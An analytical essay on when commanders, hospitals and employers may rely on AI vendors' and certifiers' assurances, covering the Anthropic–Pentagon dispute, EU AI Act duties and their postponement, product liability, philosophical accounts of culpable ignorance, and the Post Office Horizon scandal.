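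Permission for "all lawful uses" does not solve the problem. The law forbids attacks with weapons that forces cannot direct at a specific military target, so a model's unreliability may itself make a use unlawful. She also could not rely on Claude's official approvals. The department had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude had high-level certifications for cloud security. These approvals are evidence that Anthropic could protect secrets, but they do not show whether Claude could tell a launcher from a tractor.

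### What a vendor's silence is worth

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the department's terms, according to Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, quoted in SecurityWeek. A vendor can accept a contract term without claiming that its model is fit for every use the term allows. How much a commander can infer from a vendor's silence depends on what would have happened to the vendor if it had spoken up.

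A vendor's incentives can matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a commander thinks a model is equally likely to be fit or unfit for a task. If vendors warn their customers about 80% of unfit models and 10% of fit ones, a warning raises the probability that the model is unfit from 50% to 89%, and silence lowers it to 18%. Now suppose a vendor would lose its contract by giving a warning, so vendors warn about only 10% of unfit models and 1% of fit ones. Silence then lowers the probability only from 50% to 48%.

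Judge Karen Henderson raised a similar concern in her dissent from the Washington ruling. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), she wrote that a replacement vendor would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. The majority thought the department had a legitimate fear that Anthropic might change later versions of Claude so that they would not perform tasks the department considered necessary. Even if the majority is right, commanders may now hear less about the weaknesses of the models they use.

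### May a reasonable commander rely on other people's assurances?

The law judges commanders on the information available to them when they acted. After the Second World War, an American military tribunal tried the German general Lothar Rendulic for devastating northern Norway as his troops retreated. It acquitted him on this charge because, on the information he had, he honestly believed Soviet forces were close behind him, although they were not. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a more demanding test for attacks that harm civilians. It asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the information available.

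Relying on others can easily meet this test. Commanders have always trusted scouts, mapmakers and the factories that make their shells, and a general who tested every drone herself would have no time to command. But "reasonable use" of a test report includes noticing what it covers. If the testers flew the drone only over desert, and the general's staff tell her that the fields are full of tractors, reading only the report's 1% error rate is not reasonable use.

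Additional Protocol I also requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. What is feasible depends partly on how much time a commander allows. If her staff have 20 seconds to review each recommendation, a proper check may not be feasible, but that would be a poor excuse if she chose the pace and could have slowed it.

A vendor's warning makes it harder to claim that a failure was unforeseeable. Bo, in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, treats a programmer's ability to understand and foresee a risk as a basic threshold for criminal responsibility. Foresight matters for commanders too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway. They think she has meaningful control over it and is clearly culpable. A commander who reads a warning and ignores it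 without running any tests is less certain of the problem, since the warning may be wrong, but she can't claim that she wasn't told about the risk.

Switching vendors doesn't remove the risk either. At a hearing in May 2026, two of the Washington judges called Claude "unpredictable" and a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. A commander who replaced Claude with a rival model would still need evidence that the new model was more predictable.

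Commanders may also be the first to face legal scrutiny when an AI system causes harm. Bo observes that debates about autonomous weapons usually focus on users, because programmers seem too far removed from the harm. She sees the same tendency with self-driving cars. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, US safety investigators found failings by both the safety driver and Uber. Prosecutors charged the driver, but the criminal investigation of the company ended without charges.

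A reasonable commander can probably accept the testers' figures and the reviewers' legal opinion if both cover the version she has and her intended use, and if she knows of no serious warning to the contrary. She cannot rely on them to decide whether the drone is suitable for her area, which they have never seen. If they tell her only that the drone is "approved", she may not realise that she needs to ask about tractors.

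## What does EU law require of providers and deployers?

The European Union's AI Act classes the sepsis alarm as *high-risk*, along with software for hiring staff, scoring borrowers and many other uses that can endanger people's health, safety or rights. The Act exempts the general's drone because it is used only for military purposes. Providers of high-risk systems must find out what the systems can do and tell their customers, and deployers must appoint people who can use that information.

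Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The high-risk rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems used for purposes that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. These dates are 16 and 12 months later than the original ones, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

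Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". For deployers, though, the delay has a lasting effect. A system already on the market when the rules take effect is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, and the date that matters is when the provider sold the first unit of that type and model. A private hospital could therefore buy a sepsis alarm in 2031 that nobody had assessed under the AI Act. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. Software usually changes often, so many of these exemptions may lapse, but a buyer should ask when the first unit went on sale and what has changed since.

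### How a provider gets a system to market

Suppose a company has built a tool that scores job applications. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces Article 16 of the Act, which lists the provider's duties. Together with the articles it refers to, it requires roughly these steps:

1. The company decides whether the tool is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of use, and employment is the fourth. A system in one of these areas can escape the label if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task, but not if it profiles people, as a tool that scores applicants does.
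2. It makes the tool meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It also sets up a quality management system.
3. It carries out a *conformity assessment*, the procedure that shows whether the tool meets those requirements.
4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, by which it takes responsibility for the tool's compliance.
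5. It puts the CE mark on the tool or its documents and enters the tool in an EU database.
6. It monitors the tool after sale, and carries out a new assessment if it substantially modifies the tool itself.

For the third step, the company follows the internal control procedure in *Annex VI*. It checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. The company may have tested the tool thoroughly to produce these documents, but nobody outside the company has to read them before the tool goes on sale. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, such a check scores at most 1 out of 3 for independence from the provider.

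### When an outside body has to check

The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out who assesses which stand-alone systems, and the Omnibus revised the rule for products:

| System | Rules apply from | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for hiring, education, credit, policing and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces (point 1) | 2 December 2027 | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied official standards or specifications and chooses to assess the system itself |
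| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

According to the Act's preamble, most stand-alone systems need no outside check because certifiers' long experience was in product safety, and systems for hiring or education pose different kinds of risk. Lawmakers therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can later extend it to the other seven areas, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. This caution is reasonable, since a certificate from an inexperienced body might offer little assurance. But the buyer of a hiring tool has only the provider's own assessment to rely on, while the medical director can probably expect a notified body to have examined her alarm.

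According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training and testing data. It can demand further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can inspect the trained model only when every other reasonable means has failed. After issuing a certificate, it carries out periodic audits and reviews any change that could affect compliance.

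These rules are an improvement on the certification of PIP's quality system, in which the certifying body never tested an implant. But the body that assesses an AI system still starts from the provider's documents, and Annex VII does not mention unannounced visits. The provider also normally chooses the body.

The Omnibus changes this last point for a few systems. If the same company makes both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, or if the system is part of a very large online platform, the Commission's AI Office arranges any outside assessment and assigns it to a notified body. This doesn't apply to medical devices and other regulated products that a company has built on its own model. As in the Gujarat experiment, the company no longer chooses its auditor, but unlike in Gujarat, it still pays the auditor directly.

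### What the CE mark asserts

The CE mark is the provider's own statement, not the EU's, that the system conforms to the AI Act and to any other EU law that requires the mark. If a notified body had to take part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. A hiring tool's mark will normally have no number, from which the buyer can infer that the provider assessed the tool itself.

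Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the mark does not guarantee a particular error rate. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not set a figure for hiring tools or sepsis alarms.

### Unfinished standards and untried assessors

*Harmonised standards* are supposed to make words like "appropriate" more precise. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows one gains a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

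The standards are late. Slides published by the Council of the European Union show that the deadline moved from April 2025 to August 2026. To save time, the standards bodies decided to skip the final vote on drafts that did well in public consultation and to leave the comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this measure exceptional and temporary. The first standard came out in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It covers a provider's quality management procedures rather than how well any product performs.

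CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft open for comment in May 2026, according to its title page. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, gives a publication date of January 2027. In November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are developed. That seems fair, because whoever writes the standards will help decide how good a high-risk system has to be.

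The delay affects providers unevenly. Without a standard or an official substitute, the provider of a face recognition system must have a notified body assess it. The provider of a hiring tool may do its own assessment even if no standard exists, so it decides both what counts as accurate enough and whether its tool qualifies.

Notified bodies are not fully ready either. For now, those already approved under product laws may assess the AI in those products if authorities have checked certain aspects of their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus also introduces codes for the kinds of AI each body is competent to assess, including separate codes for structured data, text, images and generative AI. The medical director can easily use these codes to check expertise. Her alarm uses tables of blood results and vital signs,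 so she can ask whether the body that assessed it holds the code for structured data.

### What the provider has to explain

A high-risk system must come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and how the provider measured it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or endanger people. If the alarm's provider knows about the trouble with kidney patients, the instructions must disclose it.

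The provider has to report performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", and provide information that helps explain an output only "where applicable". A provider that had never measured how well the alarm works in patients on beta blockers might argue that reporting this was not appropriate.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page describes the people who oversee a system in use. The provider has to supply it in such a way that they can:

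- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop it safely.

The first item is the closest the Act comes to part (a) of the tracing condition. The provider has to make understanding possible, and the deployer has to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together these duties resemble the reading of "in the position to understand" that requires both access to an explanation and enough background to follow it. But the overseer may be a ward nurse who had no part in the purchase, and the Act doesn't require the medical director who signed the contract to understand the alarm.

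The Omnibus also weakened the Act's general duty on staff understanding. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required providers and deployers of all AI systems to take measures to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but need not "guarantee any specific level" in any individual. The lawmakers thought the old duty was unsuitable for some organisations and burdensome for small ones. A deployer can probably now comply by offering a sensible course, even if some of its staff learn very little from it. Overseers of high-risk systems will still have to be competent, but that rule doesn't apply until the new dates.

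### Where a deployer can rely on the provider

The deployer's main duties are on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, and the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights is in Article 27. They leave different amounts of room for reliance:

| Duty | How far the deployer can rely on the provider |
|---|---|
| Use the system properly | Mostly, by following the provider's instructions |
| Appoint overseers | For a description of the oversight needed, but not for finding competent people |
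| Ensure that input data are relevant and representative | Not for data that the deployer controls |
| Monitor the system | For advice on what to watch |
| Suspend use and report risks | Not at all, once the deployer has reason to suspect a risk |
| Assess effects on fundamental rights | In similar cases, by using an assessment the provider has already made |

The duty to suspend use is the clearest limit on trust. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system according to its instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using the system. If nurses report that the alarm keeps missing patients on beta blockers, the hospital can't justify continuing to use it by saying that it followed the provider's instructions.

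Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a system only "on the basis of the instructions for use", so vague instructions may produce weak monitoring. It also does not require deployers to test a system on their own patients or applicants, a step Wong and colleagues recommended for Epic's sepsis model. A hospital could fully comply with Article 26 and still not know how often the model missed sepsis on its own wards.

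Article 27 comes closer to requiring local knowledge. Public bodies and private providers of public services must assess how most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before first using them. So must deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They have to describe how they will use the system, who is likely to be affected in that context, what harm those people might suffer, who will oversee the system and what will happen if things go wrong. They then report the results to the authorities. Gill-Pedro notes that Parliament added this duty, which was not in the Commission's proposal, and that it then met further opposition.

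Article 27(2) lets a deployer rely "in similar cases" on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. This makes sense for risks that are the same everywhere, such as a tool's difficulty in reading foreign diplomas, but less sense for risks that depend on the deployer's own procedures and the people it serves, which the provider has usually never seen. The deployer therefore has to judge whether its case is similar, and it has to update the assessment when circumstances change.

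### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on all the provider's duties if it does one of three things:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- it substantially modifies such a system, and the result is still high-risk;
- it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The third is easy to do by accident. A manager who uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants has probably given it a high-risk purpose, and her company would then have to carry out a conformity assessment on a system it did not build.

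The original provider must help a new provider in this position. The Omnibus makes clear that this help includes providing sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk. If the chatbot's terms of use include such a statement, the company could have to demonstrate compliance without a right to the information it would need. The manager should check the terms for this before she uploads any applications.

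### Who pays when someone is harmed

The AI Act mainly provides for fines and orders, so people who suffer harm have to seek compensation under other laws. The 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A patient harmed by a sepsis alarm has to prove that the alarm was defective, meaning less safe than the law requires or people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her injury. She does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

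Under the directive, the court presumes that the alarm was defective if the patient shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. If the manufacturer shows that the alarm complied, the court does not have to presume that it was free of defects. Compliance is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. This will be rare when the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and leaves the details to the provider. A CE mark or a notified body's certificate may still be useful evidence, but neither is conclusive.

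The manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time. This standard is objective, so a manufacturer would not meet it by showing that it never tested patients on beta blockers. Some countries may exclude this defence.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they presume a defect. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that her allegation is likely.

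The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules weakens these claims. Until August 2028, a patient can't cite a breach of those rules to show that her alarm was defective, although she may be able to cite a breach of medical device law.

The hospital is not normally liable under the directive unless it substantially modified the alarm outside the manufacturer's control. The directive does not list notified bodies as liable parties either. Patients who want compensation from the hospital or a notified body have to claim under national law, as the women with PIP implants did.

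In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to help with such claims where someone has to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a deployer had failed to follow the instructions, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that this failure led to the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement and would withdraw the proposal, which it did later that year.

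### An employer and a self-assessed hiring tool

Suppose a private supermarket chain buys a hiring tool that first went on sale in February 2028. The tool scores applications, and the chain interviews the highest-scoring applicants. The tool has a CE mark with no number after it. According to the instructions, it is suitable for every kind of job, but the provider tested it on 8,000 applications for office work. In those tests, it selected women at 0.95 times the rate for men.

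The chain has to appoint a competent overseer, tell applicants and any affected employees and their representatives about the tool, and keep the tool's logs for at least six months. It should also be careful about putting its own logo on the tool, because that could make it the provider. It doesn't have to repeat the provider's conformity assessment or commission an outside audit. It also doesn't need a fundamental rights assessment, because it is not a public body and doesn't provide a public service. A public hospital that bought the same tool would need one.

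The chain uses the tool to hire warehouse staff. From the first 1,000 applicants, the tool selects 60 of the 400 women (15%) and 150 of the 600 men (25%), so the impact ratio is 0.15/0.25, or 0.60. If the tool selected women and men at the same underlying rate, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times. The overseer investigates and finds that the tool marks applicants down for gaps in their work history, which are more common among the women because many of them took time off to raise children.

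A low ratio could reflect a difference in relevant qualifications, so it does not prove unlawful discrimination. But the overseer now knows why the ratio is low, and she has no evidence that a career break makes anyone worse at warehouse work. The chain has good reason to think the tool endangers a fundamental right even when staff use it as instructed, so it must suspend the tool and inform the provider and the authorities.

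Suppose the overseer never compared the two rates, and a rejected applicant sues. The Product Liability Directive won't help her, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not discrimination on its own. She can bring a claim against the chain under equality law. Once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the chain has to prove that there was none, or that marking people down for career breaks was an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. It can't defend itself by showing that it relied in good faith on the provider's figures, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that an employer's liability for sex discrimination does not depend on fault.

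Her main difficulty is evidence, because she knows only that the chain rejected her. In *Meister* (2012) the same court held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired or why, though a refusal to disclose anything can count against the employer. The AI Act will add a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in such a decision. The chain can give her that explanation only if someone there understands the tool well enough or the provider is willing to help.

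If the chain loses, it may try to recover the money from the provider under their contract. It would have a good case if the 0.95 figure was false. If the figure was correct, the provider can reply that it disclosed in its instructions that the tests covered only office jobs, and that the chain could have counted its own applicants.

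## When is relying on a vendor or certifier blameworthy?

The supermarket chain could lose its discrimination case even if nobody there had been careless, but people can often escape blame by showing that they did not know. If the medical director did not know that the sepsis alarm tends to miss patients with kidney failure, her ignorance may excuse her. Philosophers call ignorance that is a person's own fault *culpable ignorance*, and it is a much weaker excuse.

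### The earlier failure

Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) discusses a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He doesn't know the dose is dangerous because he never read the issue of his medical journal that reported the danger. Smith calls a failure like this a *benighting act*, because it leaves the doctor ignorant when he later treats the baby. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's pilot also committed one when he failed to check his aircraft, though he could have. The director's benighting act might be signing the contract without reading the page of the vendor's report that lists the patients it left out of its tests.

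Philosophers disagree about what such a doctor is to blame for. Conservatives, as Smith calls them, think culpable ignorance is no excuse, so they blame him for harming the baby. Moderates think it is a partial excuse. Liberals think it is a full excuse, so they blame him only for neglecting his journal. Suppose two directors skip the same page, and a patient dies at one hospital but not the other. Liberals would blame both directors equally, while conservatives would also blame one of them for the death. Most philosophers think culpable ignorance is not a full excuse, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), but Smith disagrees.

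### Must someone have knowingly done wrong?

The whole dispute assumes that the earlier failure was blameworthy. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman think this is much rarer than people suppose. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if she is to blame for the ignorance.
2. People cannot simply choose what to believe, so she is to blame for the ignorance only if it came from something she did or failed to do earlier.
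3. She is to blame for that earlier failure only if she knew at the time that it was wrong, or if her ignorance of this was also her fault.
4. If it was her fault, a still earlier failure must explain why, and the same test applies to that one.

Blame therefore has to start with somebody who knew that, all things considered, she should not do something, and did it anyway.

Suppose the director skipped the page because she assumed the regulator had dealt with any gaps in the tests. She would have known better if she had gone to a training day on buying medical software. If she stayed away while thinking she ought to go, she can be to blame for the purchase as well. If she thought the day would teach her nothing, she is blameless unless that belief was itself her fault. Few people could reconstruct their own thoughts that far back, and outsiders have even less chance. Rosen concludes that it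 is very hard to tell whether anyone is to blame for what they did in ignorance.

William FitzPatrick replies with the example of Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his methods are "permissibly aggressive" and has never done anything in business that he believed was wrong. FitzPatrick still blames him for his ignorance if others could reasonably have expected him to know better, given his abilities and opportunities, and he didn't because of a vice such as overconfidence, laziness or incuriosity, even if he never noticed the vice.

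Neil Levy, who also doubts that novices can choose well between experts, objects that Mr Potter sees no reason to question himself. Levy thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to act on reasons they cannot see, even if a vice blinds them.

In 2007, Alexander Guerrero took a position between the two, arguing that people can be to blame if they knew their action might be wrong. When an action could do serious harm, someone who is unsure whether it is wrong should hold back, and she can be to blame for going ahead even if her uncertainty is not her fault.

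### The director who never thought to ask

Suppose the director never thinks to ask which patients the vendor tested. Rosen and Zimmerman would excuse her unless this failure resulted from an earlier wrong she knowingly committed. FitzPatrick would consider what people could expect of someone in her job. She is a doctor, and doctors know that a drug may be safe for adults and unsafe for children. The vendor's report was on her desk. If she never asked because software bored her, or because the vendor was famous, FitzPatrick would probably blame her. He could excuse a director who bought one of the first such alarms, when no hospital asked this question and no guidance mentioned it.

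FitzPatrick's answer seems better in this case. The strict view has the odd result that a director who worries about the tests but keeps putting off reading about them is to blame, while one who never thinks about them is not. Levy's objection also fits Mr Potter better than it fits the thoughtless director. Mr Potter sees nothing wrong with being ruthless, but she believes it is her job to make sure equipment is safe, even if she wasn't thinking about this when she signed. She therefore had a reason of her own to ask. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers who accept most of the strict argument think such a background belief is enough for blame.

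A hospital can make the dispute matter less by adding a box to its purchase form for "patients left out of the vendor's tests". Everyone who fills in the form will then think about whether any patients were left out. A director who knows she should complete the box but leaves it empty is to blame on either view.

### What counts against a buyer

Some mistakes are hard to excuse because avoiding them takes no expertise. The clearest example is relying on a certificate issued for a different version of the product or a different use. Anyone can compare two version numbers or notice that a certificate for adult wards does not cover a children's ward.

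Reliance that was reasonable at first may become blameworthy if warning signs appear, such as nurses reporting missed cases or the vendor no longer answering questions.

Relying on a vendor with a financial interest in the sale is a weaker sign of fault, since nearly every buyer does so to some extent. The director does nothing wrong by reading the vendor's figures. But given Guerrero's doubts about experts who have a stake in the matter, she may be to blame if she relied on those figures alone when she could have gotten figures from another hospital.

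How much more she should have done depends on the stakes and the price of checking, and van den Hoven's rule about meta-task responsibility combines the two. Suppose a silent trial of the alarm would cost €40,000. The director thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault, that a trial would reveal such a fault 80% of the time, and that an undetected fault would cause four deaths over the contract. The trial would then prevent 0.1 × 0.8 × 4 = 0.32 deaths on average, at about €125,000 per death prevented. A health service in a rich country would probably consider that good value. Emailing the vendor to ask for its results in kidney patients costs almost nothing, so she should do it even if she thinks it is very unlikely to reveal a problem.

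Reliance is most blameworthy when the buyer deliberately avoids learning the truth. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered a company that had copied a rival's deep fryer. The company hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him about the copying. He missed the rival's patent and wrote a favourable letter. The court held that the company had been wilfully blind, which requires believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirming it. A hospital would be doing much the same if it hired a consultant to approve the alarm and hid the nurses' complaints from him. Even on the strict view, whoever made that decision would be easy to blame, because people who hide evidence from their own adviser usually know they shouldn't.

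### Four hospitals with the same alarm

Suppose four hospitals called Ashby, Brook, Calder and Dunmore use the same alarm. At each of them, a patient with kidney failure dies of sepsis after the alarm fails to go off.

Ashby treats many kidney patients, so its director asked for results on patients like hers before buying the alarm. The vendor said the alarm had caught 82 of 100 such cases, and an outside tester who had seen the data confirmed the figure. After the death, investigators discovered that the vendor had deleted many of the missed cases before the tester arrived. The director is not to blame on either view.

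She is in this position partly because she received a good answer. If the vendor had replied that it had no results for kidney patients and she had bought the alarm anyway, without taking any precautions, she might be more to blame than someone who never asked, because she would have known about the risk. Directors therefore have an incentive not to ask. But a director who didn't ask for that reason would be choosing not to know, which is worse than not thinking to ask.

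Brook holds a certificate for version 3.1, but its wards run version 3.2. The vendor announced by letter that it had changed how the alarm uses creatinine, and the director filed the letter without rechecking the certificate. On FitzPatrick's view she is to blame, because comparing the two would have taken her a minute. On the strict view she has an excuse if the mismatch never occurred to her. She would have a better excuse on both views if the vendor had installed the new version overnight and told nobody. If version 3.1 had the same fault and the certifier had missed it, noticing the mismatch might not have saved the patient, so it would be harder to blame the director for the death, though she would still have been careless.

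At Calder, the vendor had promised that the alarm would catch 80% of cases. It missed two of the first four kidney patients who developed sepsis. An alarm that caught 80% would miss at least two of four about 18% of the time, so the director could reasonably wait for more evidence, provided she warned the nurses. By the end of the year the alarm had missed seven of 12, and an alarm that caught 80% would miss that many only about 0.4% of the time. She forwarded the nurses' complaints to the vendor, which blamed the staff for entering data late, and she changed nothing.

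Calder's director is the most blameworthy of the four. The vendor had an obvious reason to blame the nurses, and someone at the hospital could have checked in an afternoon whether the data in those 12 cases were late. Even without switching the alarm off, she could have told the nurses to ignore its silence when a patient had kidney failure. Rosen and Zimmerman would excuse her if she sincerely believed that the vendor's reply settled the matter, but they could blame her if she closed the email thinking that someone ought to look into it.

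Dunmore is a small clinic with too few patients to test the alarm. No other product is available, and no larger hospital will share its results. Unlike Brook's director, Dunmore's knows that nobody has checked the alarm on patients like hers. Guerrero's advice to hold back when unsure doesn't settle what she should do, because going without an alarm is also risky. If the alarm only adds warnings to the checks that nurses already make, using it is probably reasonable. But she would be to blame if she cancelled the nurses' night rounds because the clinic now had an alarm, since she would be making patients depend on something she knew she couldn't check.

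### How the law treats people who rely on advice

Company directors face a similar problem, because they have to approve accounts, mergers and bonuses that they could not have worked out themselves. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* makes the board responsible for directing the company. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on an expert. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018), the protection has three conditions:

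- the directors believe that the advice is within the expert's professional competence;
- they or the company selected the expert with reasonable care;
- they rely on the advice in good faith.

Delaware's Supreme Court has refused to protect directors who barely looked at what they were approving. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a board agreed to sell its company after a two-hour meeting, based on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. The court said the law protects good-faith reliance but not "blind" reliance. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), it added that directors can lose their protection by overlooking something so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert had advised. Brook's director might fail this test if the vendor's letter had plainly warned her that the certificate no longer applied.

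The Australian case *ASIC v Healey* (2011) shows what a court may expect non-experts to notice. The directors of Centro, a shopping centre owner, approved accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Although the company's finance staff had prepared the accounts and its auditors had not objected, the court found that the directors had breached their duties. They already knew about the debts from other board papers, so they could have spotted the mistake by reading the accounts carefully. They could take advice on technical questions, but they still had to read and think about what they approved. The same standard suits a hospital. The director need not repeat the vendor's calculations, but she should read what she signs and compare it with what she knows about her own wards.

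The EU's Court of Justice was stricter in *Schenker* (2013). A group of Austrian freight companies had fixed prices for years. A law firm had advised them that the arrangement was legal, and an Austrian court had classed it as a minor cartel. The Court of Justice held that neither the advice nor the Austrian ruling exempted them from a fine, because they must have been aware that they were restricting competition. The court's adviser, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, had proposed excusing companies that relied in good faith on an independent specialist lawyer who knew all the facts, unless the advice was obviously wrong.

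The freight companies in *Schenker* knew what they were doing and were mistaken only about the law. Most directors who buy a faulty alarm are mistaken about the facts, so *Schenker* is a poor guide to how much blame they deserve. It is closer to the case of a hospital that knows its alarm misses kidney patients but whose lawyer has written that this is acceptable.

EU rules on credit ratings require some checking even if nothing has gone wrong. Before the financial crisis of 2008, many investors bought bad mortgage debt because rating agencies had given it top ratings. Since 2013, EU law has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to assess credit risks for themselves, and forbidden them to rely "solely or mechanistically" on ratings. When supervisors judge a firm's methods, they take into account the nature, scale and complexity of its business. Under a similar rule for medical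 AI, a hospital could use a certificate as evidence but would also have to do some checking of its own, and Dunmore would have to do less than Ashby. But a firm can satisfy an inattentive supervisor with a token assessment that always agrees with the rating.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office kept trusting a vendor for well over a decade while evidence against it accumulated. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon, which did not use AI, sometimes reported that money was missing when it wasn't. The Post Office demanded the money from the *postmasters* who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and that about 10,000 were eligible to claim compensation.

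In 2021, 42 people appealed together against their convictions. The Post Office's lawyers argued that it had been entitled to rely on Fujitsu's assurances that the early problems were over. They asked when it had stopped being reasonable to believe Fujitsu. The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) describes several events that help to answer this:

| Date | What happened |
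|---|---|
| April 2001 | A Fujitsu record noted that Royal Mail's own engineers had visited a branch and seen Horizon show sales that nobody had made. Fujitsu blamed the users. |
| 2010 | Staff from both companies discussed a bug that was affecting about 40 branches. They had not told the branches, and a note warned that news of it could reduce confidence in Horizon. |
| August 2010 | A senior manager warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court, and that all prosecutions would have to stop if people thought it doubted its own system. |
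| January 2012 | The board asked whether press criticism of Horizon had any substance. Part of the answer was that the Post Office had won every prosecution that used Horizon evidence. |
| July 2013 | A barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had vouched for Horizon in witness statements without mentioning two bugs he knew about. |

The answer to the board was circular. It used postmasters' convictions as evidence that Horizon was reliable, but the courts had convicted them partly because the Post Office had told the courts that it was. The convictions were therefore no more independent than the verdict of a certifier that copies another certifier.

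The Post Office could also have checked far more easily than most hospitals can. Its contract gave it the right to any information that Fujitsu held about Horizon, and Fujitsu kept a record of every key that branch staff pressed. But the Post Office did not use these records in disputes with postmasters, because obtaining them took time and money. When lawyers for the postmistress Seema Misra asked for Horizon data in 2009, officials objected to the cost, and a court convicted her the following year.

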